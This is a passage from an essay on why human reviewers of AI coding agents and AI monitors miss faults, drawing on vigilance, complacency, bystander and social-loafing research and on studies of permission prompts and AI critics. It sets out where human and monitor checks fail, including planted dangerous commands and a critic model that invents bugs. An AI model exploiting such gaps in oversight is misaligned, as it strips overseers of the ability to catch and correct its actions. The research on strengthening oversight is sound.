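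Experts show the same effect. More than 99% of screening mammograms are free of cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal workload over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When radiologists later read the same hundred cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed only 12%. Greater motivation to find cancer is an unlikely explanation for the difference.

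Some of this is what a sensible decision-maker would do. If a fraction p of items is faulty, the threshold that minimises expected cost is

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′, where β = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Suppose a reviewer with d′ = 2 considers misses and false alarms equally bad. If half of the items are faulty, her best threshold is 1, and she catches 84% of the faults. If one in a hundred is faulty, her best threshold is about 3.3, and she catches only 10%, even though her ability to tell good items from faulty ones hasn't changed. If she then decides that a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, her best threshold returns to 1 and she again catches 84%.

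It is hard to infer motivation from a catch rate, because a reviewer who expects fewer faults and one who cares less about them will both need stronger evidence before flagging a fault. An employer that also counts false alarms still can't tell the two apart from those figures alone.

Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their previous answer in a rare-target search, and most of the extra misses caused by the targets' rarity disappeared. People had been pressing "no" out of habit and noticing a moment later. Wolfe's group then showed that in harder searches, such as simulated luggage, people failed to notice many rare targets even when they could correct themselves. Giving Ines a short time to undo an approval might therefore let her correct some slips, but it won't help with lines she never read.

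### Complacency about a reliable machine

Ines works beside an AI monitor, so she also has to decide how closely to check a machine that is nearly always right. Checking such a machine less is called complacency. The classic experiment on it is by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993).

Their participants worked at a flight simulator, where they tracked a moving target, managed the fuel and watched a set of gauges. An automated system found and corrected most gauge faults, and the participants were supposed to catch the rest. For one group, the system was equally reliable throughout. For another, its reliability switched between high and low every ten minutes. The first group caught about 33% of the faults the system missed and the second about 82%, a difference that emerged after about 20 minutes.

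In a second experiment, participants had only the gauges to watch. They caught the faults the automation missed very efficiently, whether or not its reliability varied. Complacency in the first experiment therefore seems to have come from having something else to do. People put their attention where they thought it was needed, and they thought the automated task needed less. A developer who answers permission prompts while writing software is in much the same position as the first experiment's participants. Someone whose only task is to review an agent's actions may be less prone to complacency, though more prone to boredom.

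The psychologist Neville Moray objected that people are too quick to accuse operators of complacency. An operator who seldom checks a reliable gauge may be checking it as often as is worthwhile, and will still miss a fault that occurs between checks. To show that the operator was complacent, a critic has to work out how often a good operator would have checked and show that this one checked less often. The same applies to AI monitors. A reviewer who misses one fault may have divided her time reasonably, so the miss doesn't prove that she checked too little.

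### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge's 1983 paper, *Ironies of Automation*, is best known for its point that operators lose skills they no longer practice, but its other ironies apply to AI monitors at least as well. Designers automate a job because they think people do it unreliably, yet they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. They also ask operators to judge whether an automatic controller is performing well, even though they chose the controller because it outperforms the operators.

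Bainbridge drew on Mackworth's research to argue that when little is happening on a display, even a highly motivated person can't watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the watching, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. An AI monitor is this kind of alarm for a coding agent, and many companies rely on someone like Ines to notice when it fails.

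The comparison with a control room isn't exact, because a permission prompt usually stays on the screen until somebody answers it, whereas the double step on Mackworth's clock was over in an instant. Ines can leave to make coffee without missing a prompt, but she can still answer one without reading it. The more relevant process in that case is probably habituation, in which people respond less and less to something that keeps recurring without consequence.

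### What keeps people alert

In the flight simulator, people monitored far better when the automation's reliability varied, but no company will want to make its AI monitor worse on purpose. Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that handing the automated task back to people for ten minutes in the middle of a session also improved their monitoring afterwards. A software team could do something similar by withholding the monitor's verdict on a random batch of changes until reviewers had given theirs.

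But the active task has to require thought. Bainbridge noted that factories had long made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, and that people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are. People would probably fill in a compulsory comment box on every approval with as little thought.

Another remedy is to make faults less rare by planting known ones, called seeded errors, in the work to test whether checkers find them. Airports already do this by projecting images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real bags. Seeded errors may train people as well as test them. *Vigilance and Target Detection* cites several studies in which people who first practised with frequent signals later did better than those who practised with rare ones, even when signals became rare for both groups. Seeding is also likely to cause more false alarms, because people who expect to find faults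 flag more harmless items.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining such planted errors with enforced breaks and with rotation between AI-assisted and unassisted work, so that missing a planted error can trigger a rest or retraining. In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney similarly suggests that banks rotate reviews among teams and name a weekly "AI skeptic" to look for mistakes that others missed. Mackworth's results directly support breaks and feedback. Rotation is plausible for the same reasons, but the case for it in AI review is still mostly extrapolation.

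### Anthropic's test with 1,053 people

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment measured what 1,053 paid professional testers let through when working with an AI coding agent. Anthropic hired them through a research vendor for a coding study, which took place in an environment built for the purpose. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what.

Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous. Anthropic gave the same commands to the AI monitor that powers auto mode.

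| | Dangerous commands blocked | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% |
| AI monitor | 937 of 1,053 | 89% |

The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The monitor's rate stayed flat regardless of session length.

This is much better evidence than the 97% approval rate in ordinary use, where most commands deserved approval, because every swapped command deserved refusal. The sample is also large, and the testers couldn't prepare because they didn't know about the test.

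Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people as they tire. Testers who click quickly are more likely than slow readers to reach their fiftieth prompt, so some of the drop could reflect who was left by then. This probably doesn't explain all of it, since people reliably habituate to repeated warnings, but the true decline within one person may be smaller than 12 points.

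The decline also accounts for little of the overall failure. If all the testers had performed at the early rate, they would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143, and the monitor would still have blocked more than five times as many. Even early on, before a long session could have worn them down, five in six missed the danger. They may have brought a habit of approving from their ordinary work, or some may not have understood the command or seen a reason to protect files that weren't theirs. A developer with a year's work in the directory might well read more closely than a paid tester working in someone else's. But people usually try harder when they know they're being evaluated, so it isn't clear whether the 13.6% is too high or too low.

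No AI monitor worked beside the testers, which is crucial for the erosion argument. They had not handed the checking over to anything, and if they were complacent, it was about the agent whose commands they were approving. The experiment shows that people failed to scrutinise a long run of prompts, but it can't show that a monitor makes them scrutinise less.

Attention was poor, and apparently got worse, without any delegation, which weakens the pessimistic reading in one respect. An employer who finds reviewers clicking through prompts after installing a monitor can't assume that the monitor is the cause. A monitor could also help by removing the safe prompts that wear attention down.

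### Careful people who approve without reading

A survey of developers supports the idea that people can be inattentive in this way and still care about safety. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. General indifference to safety doesn't easily explain why someone would review code carefully but not actions.

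Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Knowing about the danger evidently did not make them read the approval prompts carefully. But heavy users may both hear of more incidents and face more prompts, so the finding doesn't show that awareness makes people careless. The survey also relies on self-reports, and *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that people can reduce their oversight without noticing.

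Frequent approval does not necessarily mean that people trust the agent more. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that people may keep approving out of habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of AI-written code, made over months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such changes in open-source projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers made 22% fewer comments on particular lines in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first tenth. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

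Yu and colleagues think habituation is the best explanation, mainly because approvals rose as comments fell. But better code would have the same effect, since reviewers who find fewer faults comment less and approve more. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality and say they can't rule this out. Improvement is plausible because the agents received updates during the seven months. Any habituation was also to AI that writes code, and the study did not compare people who had an AI monitor with people who didn't.

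### Whether fewer prompts restore attention

A monitor can make danger rarer or more common among the items a person sees, depending on which items the person reviews. Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 89 of those along with 5% of the harmless ones. If Ines reviews everything the monitor lets through, she faces 11 dangerous commands among about 9,400, or one in roughly 860. If she reviews only what the monitor flags, about one in seven is dangerous. Research on rare targets predicts that she will spot dangerous commands poorly in the first arrangement and much better in the second, though in the second she never sees the 11 the monitor missed.

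*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) is the closest test of the hopeful case. The participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group of 34 people had to decide whether to approve each action. For another group of 44, an AI model approved eight harmless actions and left the other ten to the person, including all seven that went too far.

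The second group blocked slightly fewer of the excessive actions than the first (53.9% against 59.6%), though it should have blocked more if removing routine prompts sharpens attention. Yan did not report a direct test of that difference, but the margins of error on the study's other comparisons were about 11 or 12 points either way, so a gap of six points could easily be chance. The second group did spend longer on each prompt, about 12 seconds against 8, based on average total time divided by the number of prompts. Its members may have been paying closer attention, or the remaining prompts may just have been harder.

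A third group wrote its own rules for what the assistant could do. This also cut the number of prompts, to about 11, but these participants blocked around 20 points less than those who had to approve every action. Most of them had told the assistant to ask each time and then said yes when it did, so getting fewer prompts evidently doesn't guarantee that people read them carefully.

Yan's experiment is a weak test of recovery. Participants answered 18 prompts in a little over two minutes, which is hardly enough to tire anybody, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study did worst after 50 or more. Seven of the 18 actions were excessive, so rarity wasn't a problem that removing the routine prompts could fix. Many participants may simply have been happy to buy the lounge pass. The experiment suggests that fewer prompts don't make a fresh person more careful, but it doesn't show whether fewer prompts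 would keep somebody careful through an afternoon.

*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) tested a system that asks again only when an agent exceeds limits the user has already granted. Of its 16 participants, only 3 had said beforehand that they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. That leaves a lot of room for improvement, but a trial this small can't establish how much reducing the number of prompts would help.

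Breast screening has a longer record, with real cases. Some programmes use AI to identify low-risk mammograms, which radiologists then skip or review less intensively. The meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* found that cancer detection stayed level under these arrangements (ratio 1.02, 95% interval 0.98 to 1.07), while the number of women called back for further tests fell by 11%. If radiologists had become much less careful once AI did part of the sorting, detection would probably have dropped.

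A steady detection rate doesn't show that the radiologists' attention improved either. Each study set its AI threshold to preserve the programme's past sensitivity, so the designers were aiming for a result near 1. Any cancers that the AI wrongly set aside could also have offset extra ones that fresher radiologists found. To separate these effects, a study would have to compare how well radiologists read the same difficult scans with and without the routine ones around them. The equivalent for coding agents would be a session of several hours with very few dangerous commands. A monitor would clear the safe prompts for a randomly chosen half of the reviewers, and every reviewer would face the same dangerous prompts.

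## Diffusion of responsibility between a person and a machine

In the second version of Ines's story, she is wide awake but leaves her question about the transaction logs to the monitor, so a coffee break wouldn't have led her to pursue it herself.

Psychologists have two terms for what may be happening. Diffusion of responsibility is feeling less obliged to act because someone or something else could act. Social loafing is putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task done alone. They often occur together, but either can occur without the other. Ines might loaf while feeling fully responsible, if she believes that reading more carefully would add nothing to what the monitor finds. She might also feel that the outcome is mostly somebody else's problem and still read every line out of pride.

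Nearly all the classic research on both concerns people working or waiting beside other people. It transfers to a machine only in part.

### The bystander effect

The best-known experiment is in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (Darley and Latané, 1968). Students at New York University sat alone in small rooms and discussed college life over an intercom. One of the other speakers, in fact a recording, mentioned being prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. Some students thought they were the only person listening, while others thought one or four more students could hear it too.

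Of the students who believed they were the only listener, 85% had gone for help by the time the recording cut out, about two minutes in. The figure was 62% for students who believed one other person was listening and 31% for those who believed four others were.

However, a victim with five bystanders also has five chances of getting help. If each of n bystanders helps with probability p, the chance that at least one helps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which comes to 85%, 86% and 84% for one, two and five bystanders. The extra bystanders barely changed the victim's chance of eventually getting help, but they delayed it. Within 45 seconds, a lone bystander would have helped about half the time, while Darley and Latané estimated that no one in a group of five would have. These figures are rough, because only 13 students were tested in the five-bystander condition.

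The students who stayed in their rooms were still concerned about the victim. Many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, and Darley and Latané thought they were still torn over what to do. So Ines may still care about safety even if she fails to act on a worry. The students also said that the other listeners hadn't affected their behaviour, which the results contradict. Reviewers may likewise be sincere but wrong when their company asks whether the AI monitor has made them less likely to step in.

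Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011), in *The Bystander-Effect*, pooled 105 results from more than 7,700 participants. On average, the presence of others reduced helping by about a third of a standard deviation, and by less in dangerous emergencies. In an earlier experiment by Fischer, described in *The Psychologist*, participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50% of those who were alone went to help, against 6% of those who had company. When he was large and brutal, the figures were 44% and 40%. Most of what a reviewer sees looks more like the first case. An odd request to delete a directory, for example, is ambiguous and gives no clear sign of danger.

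The bystander effect has several possible explanations. People may feel less obliged to help when others could, they may fear looking foolish in front of an audience, or they may copy others who are doing nothing. Ng and Clifton (2026), in *Bystander effect emerges from individual psychological prospects*, showed that fear of embarrassment could be enough to produce the effect. In their model, each other person present has some chance r of disapproving if the bystander steps in. With N witnesses, the chance that somebody disapproves is s = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. The bystander acts only if embarrassment feels less than (1 − s)/s times as strong as the pride of having helped. If r is 0.12, that limit is about 7.3 for a lone witness and 1.1 for one of five. Most people feel losses roughly twice as strongly as gains, so in the model nearly everyone acts when alone and hardly anyone acts in a group of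 five.

The model reproduces the pattern across 42 studies, but diffusion of responsibility would produce a similar curve, so the fit can't show whether embarrassment or diffusion is the cause. If embarrassment is the main cause, an AI monitor should inhibit Ines less than a colleague would, because she has no reason to fear a monitor's disapproval. She might still fear that her team would disapprove if she held up a release over something the monitor had passed and she turned out to be wrong.

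### The volunteer's dilemma

Responsibility can also diffuse among people who all care and reason well. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann showed this in 1985 with a game he called the volunteer's dilemma.

Suppose N people see the same problem. If at least one of them acts, each gains a benefit b. Acting costs c, which is less than b, and nobody can see what the others are doing. Let q be the chance that any one person does nothing. Someone who acts gets b − c for certain. Someone who does nothing gets b unless everyone else also does nothing, so the expected gain is b × (1 − qᴺ⁻¹). When everyone follows the same strategy, these two must be equal, since otherwise everyone would switch to the better one. This gives

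q = (c/b)^(1/(N − 1)), and a chance that nobody acts of qᴺ = (c/b)^(N/(N − 1)).

A person on their own simply acts, because c is less than b. If acting costs a quarter of what it is worth, so that c/b = 0.25, the results are:

| People who could act | Chance that each one acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 75% | 6.25% |
| 3 | 50% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 14% | 21% |

Adding people makes the outcome worse, even though each person values it as much as before. In Darley and Latané's experiment, the victim's chance of getting help stayed level as the group grew, rather than falling.

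The game also has lopsided solutions, in which one person always acts and the others never do, so someone always attends to the problem. The difficulty is agreeing on who acts, which a team can settle by naming an owner for each change.

### Why the dilemma doesn't fit an AI monitor

An AI monitor catches some share m of the faults whatever Ines does, so her side of the game becomes an ordinary decision in which she doesn't have to predict another player's choice. Suppose a fault is present and her check would certainly find it. Her check matters only if the monitor has missed the fault, so checking is worthwhile for her when (1 − m) × b is greater than c.

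If c/b is 0.25, she should check when the monitor catches less than 75% of faults and stop when it catches more. With a monitor that catches 70%, no faults go undetected, because she is still checking. With one that catches 80%, she stops checking and a fifth of faults get through. Anthropic's monitor caught 89% in its test on dangerous commands, and at that rate 11% would get through. People don't change their behavior this abruptly, and reviewers seldom know a monitor's catch rate, but the calculation shows how a modest improvement in a monitor could make the outcome worse before further improvement makes it better again.

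When two people share a job, both may ease off because each counts on the other, but when a person shares it with a monitor, only the person can ease off. However, a human colleague who saw that Ines had stopped reading might read more carefully to compensate, or raise it with her, and a monitor built to check code does neither.

The calculation also shows why it is hard to infer motivation from how much somebody checks. Ines may stop checking because the monitor has improved (m has gone up) or because she cares less about the outcome (b has gone down). Only the second is a loss of safety motivation. If she cared twice as much, she would keep checking beside any monitor with a catch rate below 87.5%.

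### The circuit-board experiment

*Lean back or lean in?* (2023), by Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch at the Technical University of Berlin, is the most direct test of loafing beside a machine. The researchers asked 42 students to look for cracks, scratches and soldering faults in 320 images of circuit boards. The images were blurred, and the students moved a small window over them with the mouse to sharpen one part at a time. This let the software record how much of each board a student uncovered and for how long.

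Of these students, 22 worked alone. The other 20 received boards that an industrial robot arm had supposedly inspected first, with red marks around the defects. They had watched the robot at work before they started and could hear it from behind a partition, but the researchers had placed the marks in advance. The marks were correct throughout the first 240 images. In the last 80, the researchers left five defects unmarked, as if the robot had missed them.

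Those working alone found 4.2 of these five defects on average, and those working with the robot found 3.3.

Nothing else the researchers measured could explain the gap. Both groups uncovered around 90% of each board and sped up from about 19 seconds per image to about 11. They rated their effort and performance similarly, and both agreed that they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and her co-authors suspect that people in the robot group kept moving the window at the usual pace but took in less of what it revealed. They call this "looking but not seeing", and other researchers have found it in pilots who looked at a cockpit display without noticing that the aircraft was in the wrong mode.

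The result is fragile. It rests on five defects per person, and the reported p-value of .029 fits a one-sided test, whereas a two-sided test would give about .07. The students had also signed up for either a "human–robot collaboration" study or a "visual inspection" study, so the groups may have differed before they began. Scores varied much more in the robot group, which suggests that the drop in scores was large for some members and absent for others.

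Even if the finding is correct, it doesn't mean that using the robot is a bad idea. The robot's marks covered 91 of the 96 defects in the whole session, so a typical participant and the robot together found about 98%, compared with about 80% for people working alone.

### Loafing, complacency or the marks

Social loafing is usually defined as reduced effort. Cymek and her co-authors set out to study it but didn't find it by that definition, because every measure of effort was the same. People may still have made less mental effort, which mouse movements can't show. The researchers suggest measuring brain activity to find out.

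Complacency fits the timing better, since the robot had made no mistakes for 240 images. But in the flight-simulator research, complacency appeared when people had other tasks to do, and these participants had only one task.

The marks themselves may explain the result. A red box draws the eye, and a person who has just looked at one may feel they have finished checking the board. The marks also gave the robot group less practice at finding defects unaided. By the last block, someone working alone had found dozens of defects, while someone in the robot group had not come across any unmarked ones. Unmarked defects were extremely rare for that group, and people miss rare targets even when they work alone and try hard. This explanation doesn't require any loss of effort or responsibility, and it seems at least as likely as loafing.

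Separating these causes would take a version in which people know that another checker has been through the boards but can't see its marks. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, did this with human partners. Participants searched noisy images, made to resemble mammograms, for a rotated letter E. They worked alone, as the first of two inspectors or as the second. In one experiment, second inspectors couldn't see what the first had marked. In the other they saw marks from an apparently excellent partner, who then missed all nine targets in the last block. These are the average numbers of targets found out of nine:

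| | Alone | First inspector | Second inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks hidden (average per block) | 3.58 | 4.47 | 4.10 |
| Marks shown (last block) | 3.21 | 4.00 | 3.05 |

None of the differences within either row was statistically significant. When the marks were hidden, people who knew that somebody else was checking the same images worked as hard as those on their own. This is evidence against the simplest version of diffusion, in which knowing about another checker makes people work less hard. When the marks were shown, second inspectors spent less time on each image than first inspectors, but not significantly less than people working alone. They also raised far fewer false alarms than people working alone (0.42 versus 1.58), perhaps because they wanted more evidence before contradicting a good partner.

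This study is the closest to a replication of the circuit-board study, and it did not reproduce the loss. However, the partners were people instead of a robot, and the task was so hard that inspectors working alone missed most of the targets, which left less room for a partner to make them worse. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment by Onnasch and Panayotidis (2020) in which participants worked alone, with a person or with a robot to fill gift bags with cotton balls. They filled as many bags with the robot as without it, though they tended to report less effort with it.

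The psychologist Linda Skitka found a larger loss in a flight simulation with 80 students, described in *Automation*, a report for NASA. Half of the students had an automated aid that announced the events they had to respond to, but it failed to announce six out of a hundred. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. Both groups rated their effort the same. As in the circuit-board study, those with the machine did better overall.

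Skitka also asked the students who had the aid whether it had let them "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly missed more events (a correlation of .44), but the belief that the aid made them more accurate correlated with misses just as strongly. People who relied on the aid would probably agree with both statements, so we can't tell from their answers whether they felt less responsible or just trusted the aid to find things.

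### People who do more beside a machine

Working with an AI doesn't always reduce effort. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), people who shared the controls of a simulated craft with an AI made more control movements than people in all-human teams, although the AI acted about as often as a human teammate did. The extra activity was associated with worse team performance. In *I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026), where groups held discussions with an AI agent, participants in only one of the two roles reported less loafing when the interface placed the agent at a shared "roundtable" than when it kept the agent at the periphery. This finding relies on self-reports.

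People also seem reluctant to give a machine a full share of responsibility. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) asked participants to imagine that they and a teammate had made a harmful mistake while processing bank loans, with no sign of who was at fault. Participants held themselves more responsible when the teammate was an AI than when it was a person, by 7 to 10 points on a 100-point scale. They seemed to regard the AI as less free to decide for itself. But the mistakes were imagined, and participants rated their responsibility for them afterwards. Ines might have left the checking to the monitor and still accept all the blame for the deleted logs.

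### Redundant human checkers

Companies could respond to a weak human check by adding another person. Whether this works depends on how independently the two people check. If each independently catches 70% of faults, the pair catches 91%.

In Cymek's two experiments, pairs found about twice as many targets as people working alone, and slightly more than two independent inspectors should have found. In an earlier study by Cymek and Dietrich Manzey, people checked the quality of chemical products while doing two other tasks. Second checkers checked much less when they could see the verdicts of a nearly perfect first checker, but pairs still caught more than individuals did.

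The problem is worse when two people watch the same automated system. In Skitka's second experiment, 48 individuals and 48 two-person crews flew simulated flights with the unreliable aid. Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid did not announce, and crews did no better than individuals. If two observers each missed events independently at that rate, about 31%, both would miss only about one event in ten. The second crew member also had arithmetic problems to do, which may explain part of the failure. But in another experiment by Cymek, published in 2018, people who monitored an automated chemical plant in pairs each checked so much less that the pair together did not cross-check a significantly larger share of the system's decisions than one person alone. These results suggest that a company with an AI monitor may gain little by appointing two people to watch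 it together.

Hospitals have long faced a similar problem. Many require two nurses to check a dose before one of them gives it. Nurses have told interviewers that double-checking can weaken individual responsibility, and that people skip it when they are busy or defer to whoever is senior. Johanna Westbrook and colleagues (2021) observed nurses giving 5,140 doses to children in an Australian hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them, but only 36 of those got an independent one. In almost all the others, the first nurse told the second what to expect, for instance by reading out the calculated dose. These prompted checks had no significant link with fewer errors. The simpler explanation is that people are less likely to notice a wrong answer when they have been told to expect it, though the nurses may instead have made less effort because they shared the task.

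In a 2004 paper on guards at nuclear sites, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly that adding security forces may reduce security, for three reasons. Any additional guard could be the insider who helps a thief. Guards may also shirk because they assume that others will do the work. And an organisation that feels well protected may take greater risks. Sagan relied on reasoning and cases rather than experiments, so his paper shows how extra checkers could do harm but not how often they do. In the experiments above, a second checker often added less than expected but seldom made the result worse than one person's.

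All of this suggests using independent checks. Ines could record her own verdict on a change before seeing the monitor's, as Cymek's second inspectors did when the marks were hidden. This would take her longer because the monitor could no longer direct her to the suspicious lines. One study of Dutch mammography screening, which Cymek cites, found that radiologists who couldn't see a colleague's reading detected marginally more cancers as a pair but also raised slightly more false alarms.

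### Whether accountability restores effort

In 1993, Steven Karau and Kipling Williams pooled 78 studies of social loafing, on tasks from pulling ropes to generating ideas. People in groups typically tried less hard than people alone, by a little under half a standard deviation. They loafed more when nobody could evaluate their individual contribution, when the task seemed unimportant, when they expected their partners to do well and when their work duplicated somebody else's.

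A reviewer beside a good AI monitor has an excellent partner and does overlapping work, so she meets at least two of these conditions. She may not meet the first, because approvals usually carry a name, and her contribution is easy to identify if the company checks who approved what. Holding reviewers accountable is therefore an obvious remedy. It can also help distinguish loafing from exhaustion, because a loafing reviewer can try harder when she expects to answer for the result, while an exhausted one may be unable to.

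In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested the effect of accountability on students who flew simulated flights with an imperfect automated aid. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid had failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Evidently, students could have caught some of the events they missed.

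In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that making professional airline pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. These may just have been the more careful pilots. If the feeling itself helped, an employer can't produce it merely by announcing that people will have to justify their decisions, and a new rule wouldn't restore it if a monitor weakened it.

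Accountability also makes people attend to their audience. *Do the Right Thing*, an experiment with advertising staff, found that accountability could lead them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers gained less from an AI's advice when others could see how much they relied on it, although the AI was more accurate than any of them. A reviewer who must justify every approval might reject sound work to look vigilant, or approve whatever the monitor approves because nobody gets into trouble for that. Asking her to explain what she checked gives her less reason to copy the monitor than counting how often she disagreed with it.

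The 2000 experiment lacks a comparison needed to test for diffusion of responsibility. Accountability might make anybody try harder, including people who work alone and have nobody to share responsibility with. A better experiment would have four groups of reviewers, working either alone or beside a monitor, and either held accountable or not. All four groups would check work containing the same planted errors, including some that the monitor misses.

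| Effect of accountability on the catch rate | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Large beside a monitor, small alone | Diffusion or loafing |
| About equally large in both | Low effort in general |
| Little or none in either | Fatigue, or faults too hard to see |

The timing of the misses would also help to distinguish the causes. Fatigue should be slight at the start of a session, grow as it goes on, and ease after a break. Diffusion can begin with the first item, as soon as Ines knows the monitor is there, and should persist after her break.

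## Reliance on AI critics and rating assistants

Ines might also read the deletion request carefully, suspect that the company needs those logs, and then approve it because the monitor did. Here she pays attention and makes an effort, but she trusts the monitor's judgement over her own when hers is better.

Scalable oversight is especially exposed to this mistake because many of its methods show people an AI's opinion of the thing they are judging. Several experiments have tried such methods on realistic work and recorded when people gave the AI's opinion too much or too little weight.

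### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting an AI's verdict when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

| | Person accepts the verdict | Person rejects the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict is right | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| AI verdict is wrong | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

The table leaves out what the person would have decided alone. Someone who accepts a wrong verdict has over-relied on the AI only if their own check would have shown the error. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), eight pathologists reviewed the same cases with and without an AI's help. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted diagnoses, and the pathologists' answer matched its wrong answer in 93 of those 120. In 81 of the 93, the unassisted diagnosis was also wrong, so only 12 were changes from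 a right answer to a wrong one.

Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023 to look only at cases where the AI could change the outcome. Let g be the share of all cases that the person would get wrong alone and the AI gets right, and h the share that the person would get right alone and the AI gets wrong. Let T be how often the person takes the good advice in g, and R how often they resist the bad advice in h. Then, roughly,

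change in accuracy = g × T − h × (1 − R).

If the AI is much more accurate than the person, g is much larger than h, and average accuracy can rise even though the person gives in to most of the bad advice. An employer who looks only at the average won't see how often the person gives in to bad advice.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine instead of weighing all the available information. It leads to errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Most of the experiments below display an explicit verdict, so they provide more evidence about errors of commission. A monitor that lets an action through without a warning can lead to errors of omission, as the aid in Skitka's flight simulator did.

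### OpenAI's critic

The first large test on realistic code came from OpenAI. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to comment on faults in code that ChatGPT had written. They paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in the code and describe each one. They then compared CriticGPT with paid reviewers who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about fifty minutes on each piece of code.

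CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than human reviewers did. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its comments to a person's in 63% of cases. Reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more comprehensive reviews than reviewers working alone, but their reviews were no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own.

The people in these teams helped mostly by deleting some of the bad comments from CriticGPT, which invented bugs and raised petty complaints far more often than people did. The teams made fewer of these comments than CriticGPT alone but still more than people alone, which suggests that some invented bugs got past the reviewer. An invented bug wastes time and can persuade somebody to mark down code that works. McAleese and colleagues could reduce the number of invented bugs by making the critic briefer, but it then found fewer real bugs, and they didn't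 know which balance would serve reviewers best.

Reviewers often kept or deleted the critic's comments but less often added their own. The comments may have narrowed their search, or there may have been little left to find. The study does not show which, because it did not count the bugs that people would have found alone but missed with the critic's help. Measuring over-reliance would require that count.

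The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it used short pieces of code rather than whole projects and AI critics have improved a great deal since. Engineers at Anthropic, for example, now seldom mark their review tool's findings as incorrect. This saves them a lot of trouble but gives them little practice at overruling the tool.

### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured over-reliance directly. Raters judged whether each of 1,918 sentences, taken from the answers of Google's Gemini model in real conversations, was factually accurate. The correct labels came from the majority vote of three trained fact-checkers.

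They also built an AI rater from Gemini. It split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave an overall verdict. It repeated this 50 times per sentence. Its answer was the most common verdict, and its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that verdict.

The AI rater was right on 87.7% of sentences. Individual people, recruited online without any special skill in fact-checking, were right on 75.1%, and a majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the majority vote 71.3%. When the researchers used people's answers for these 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

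The improvement is small because few sentences went to people. An advantage of 10.8 percentage points on 280 sentences is about 30 more correct answers, or 1.6% of the whole set. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences on which they reported the result, which probably makes the improvement look slightly larger than it is.

People who work this way never see the AI's opinion, so they can't over-rely on it. Jain and colleagues then tested whether showing them some of the AI's work would help. There was reason to doubt that it would, since people were already better than the AI on these sentences.

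### Nine kinds of help and none

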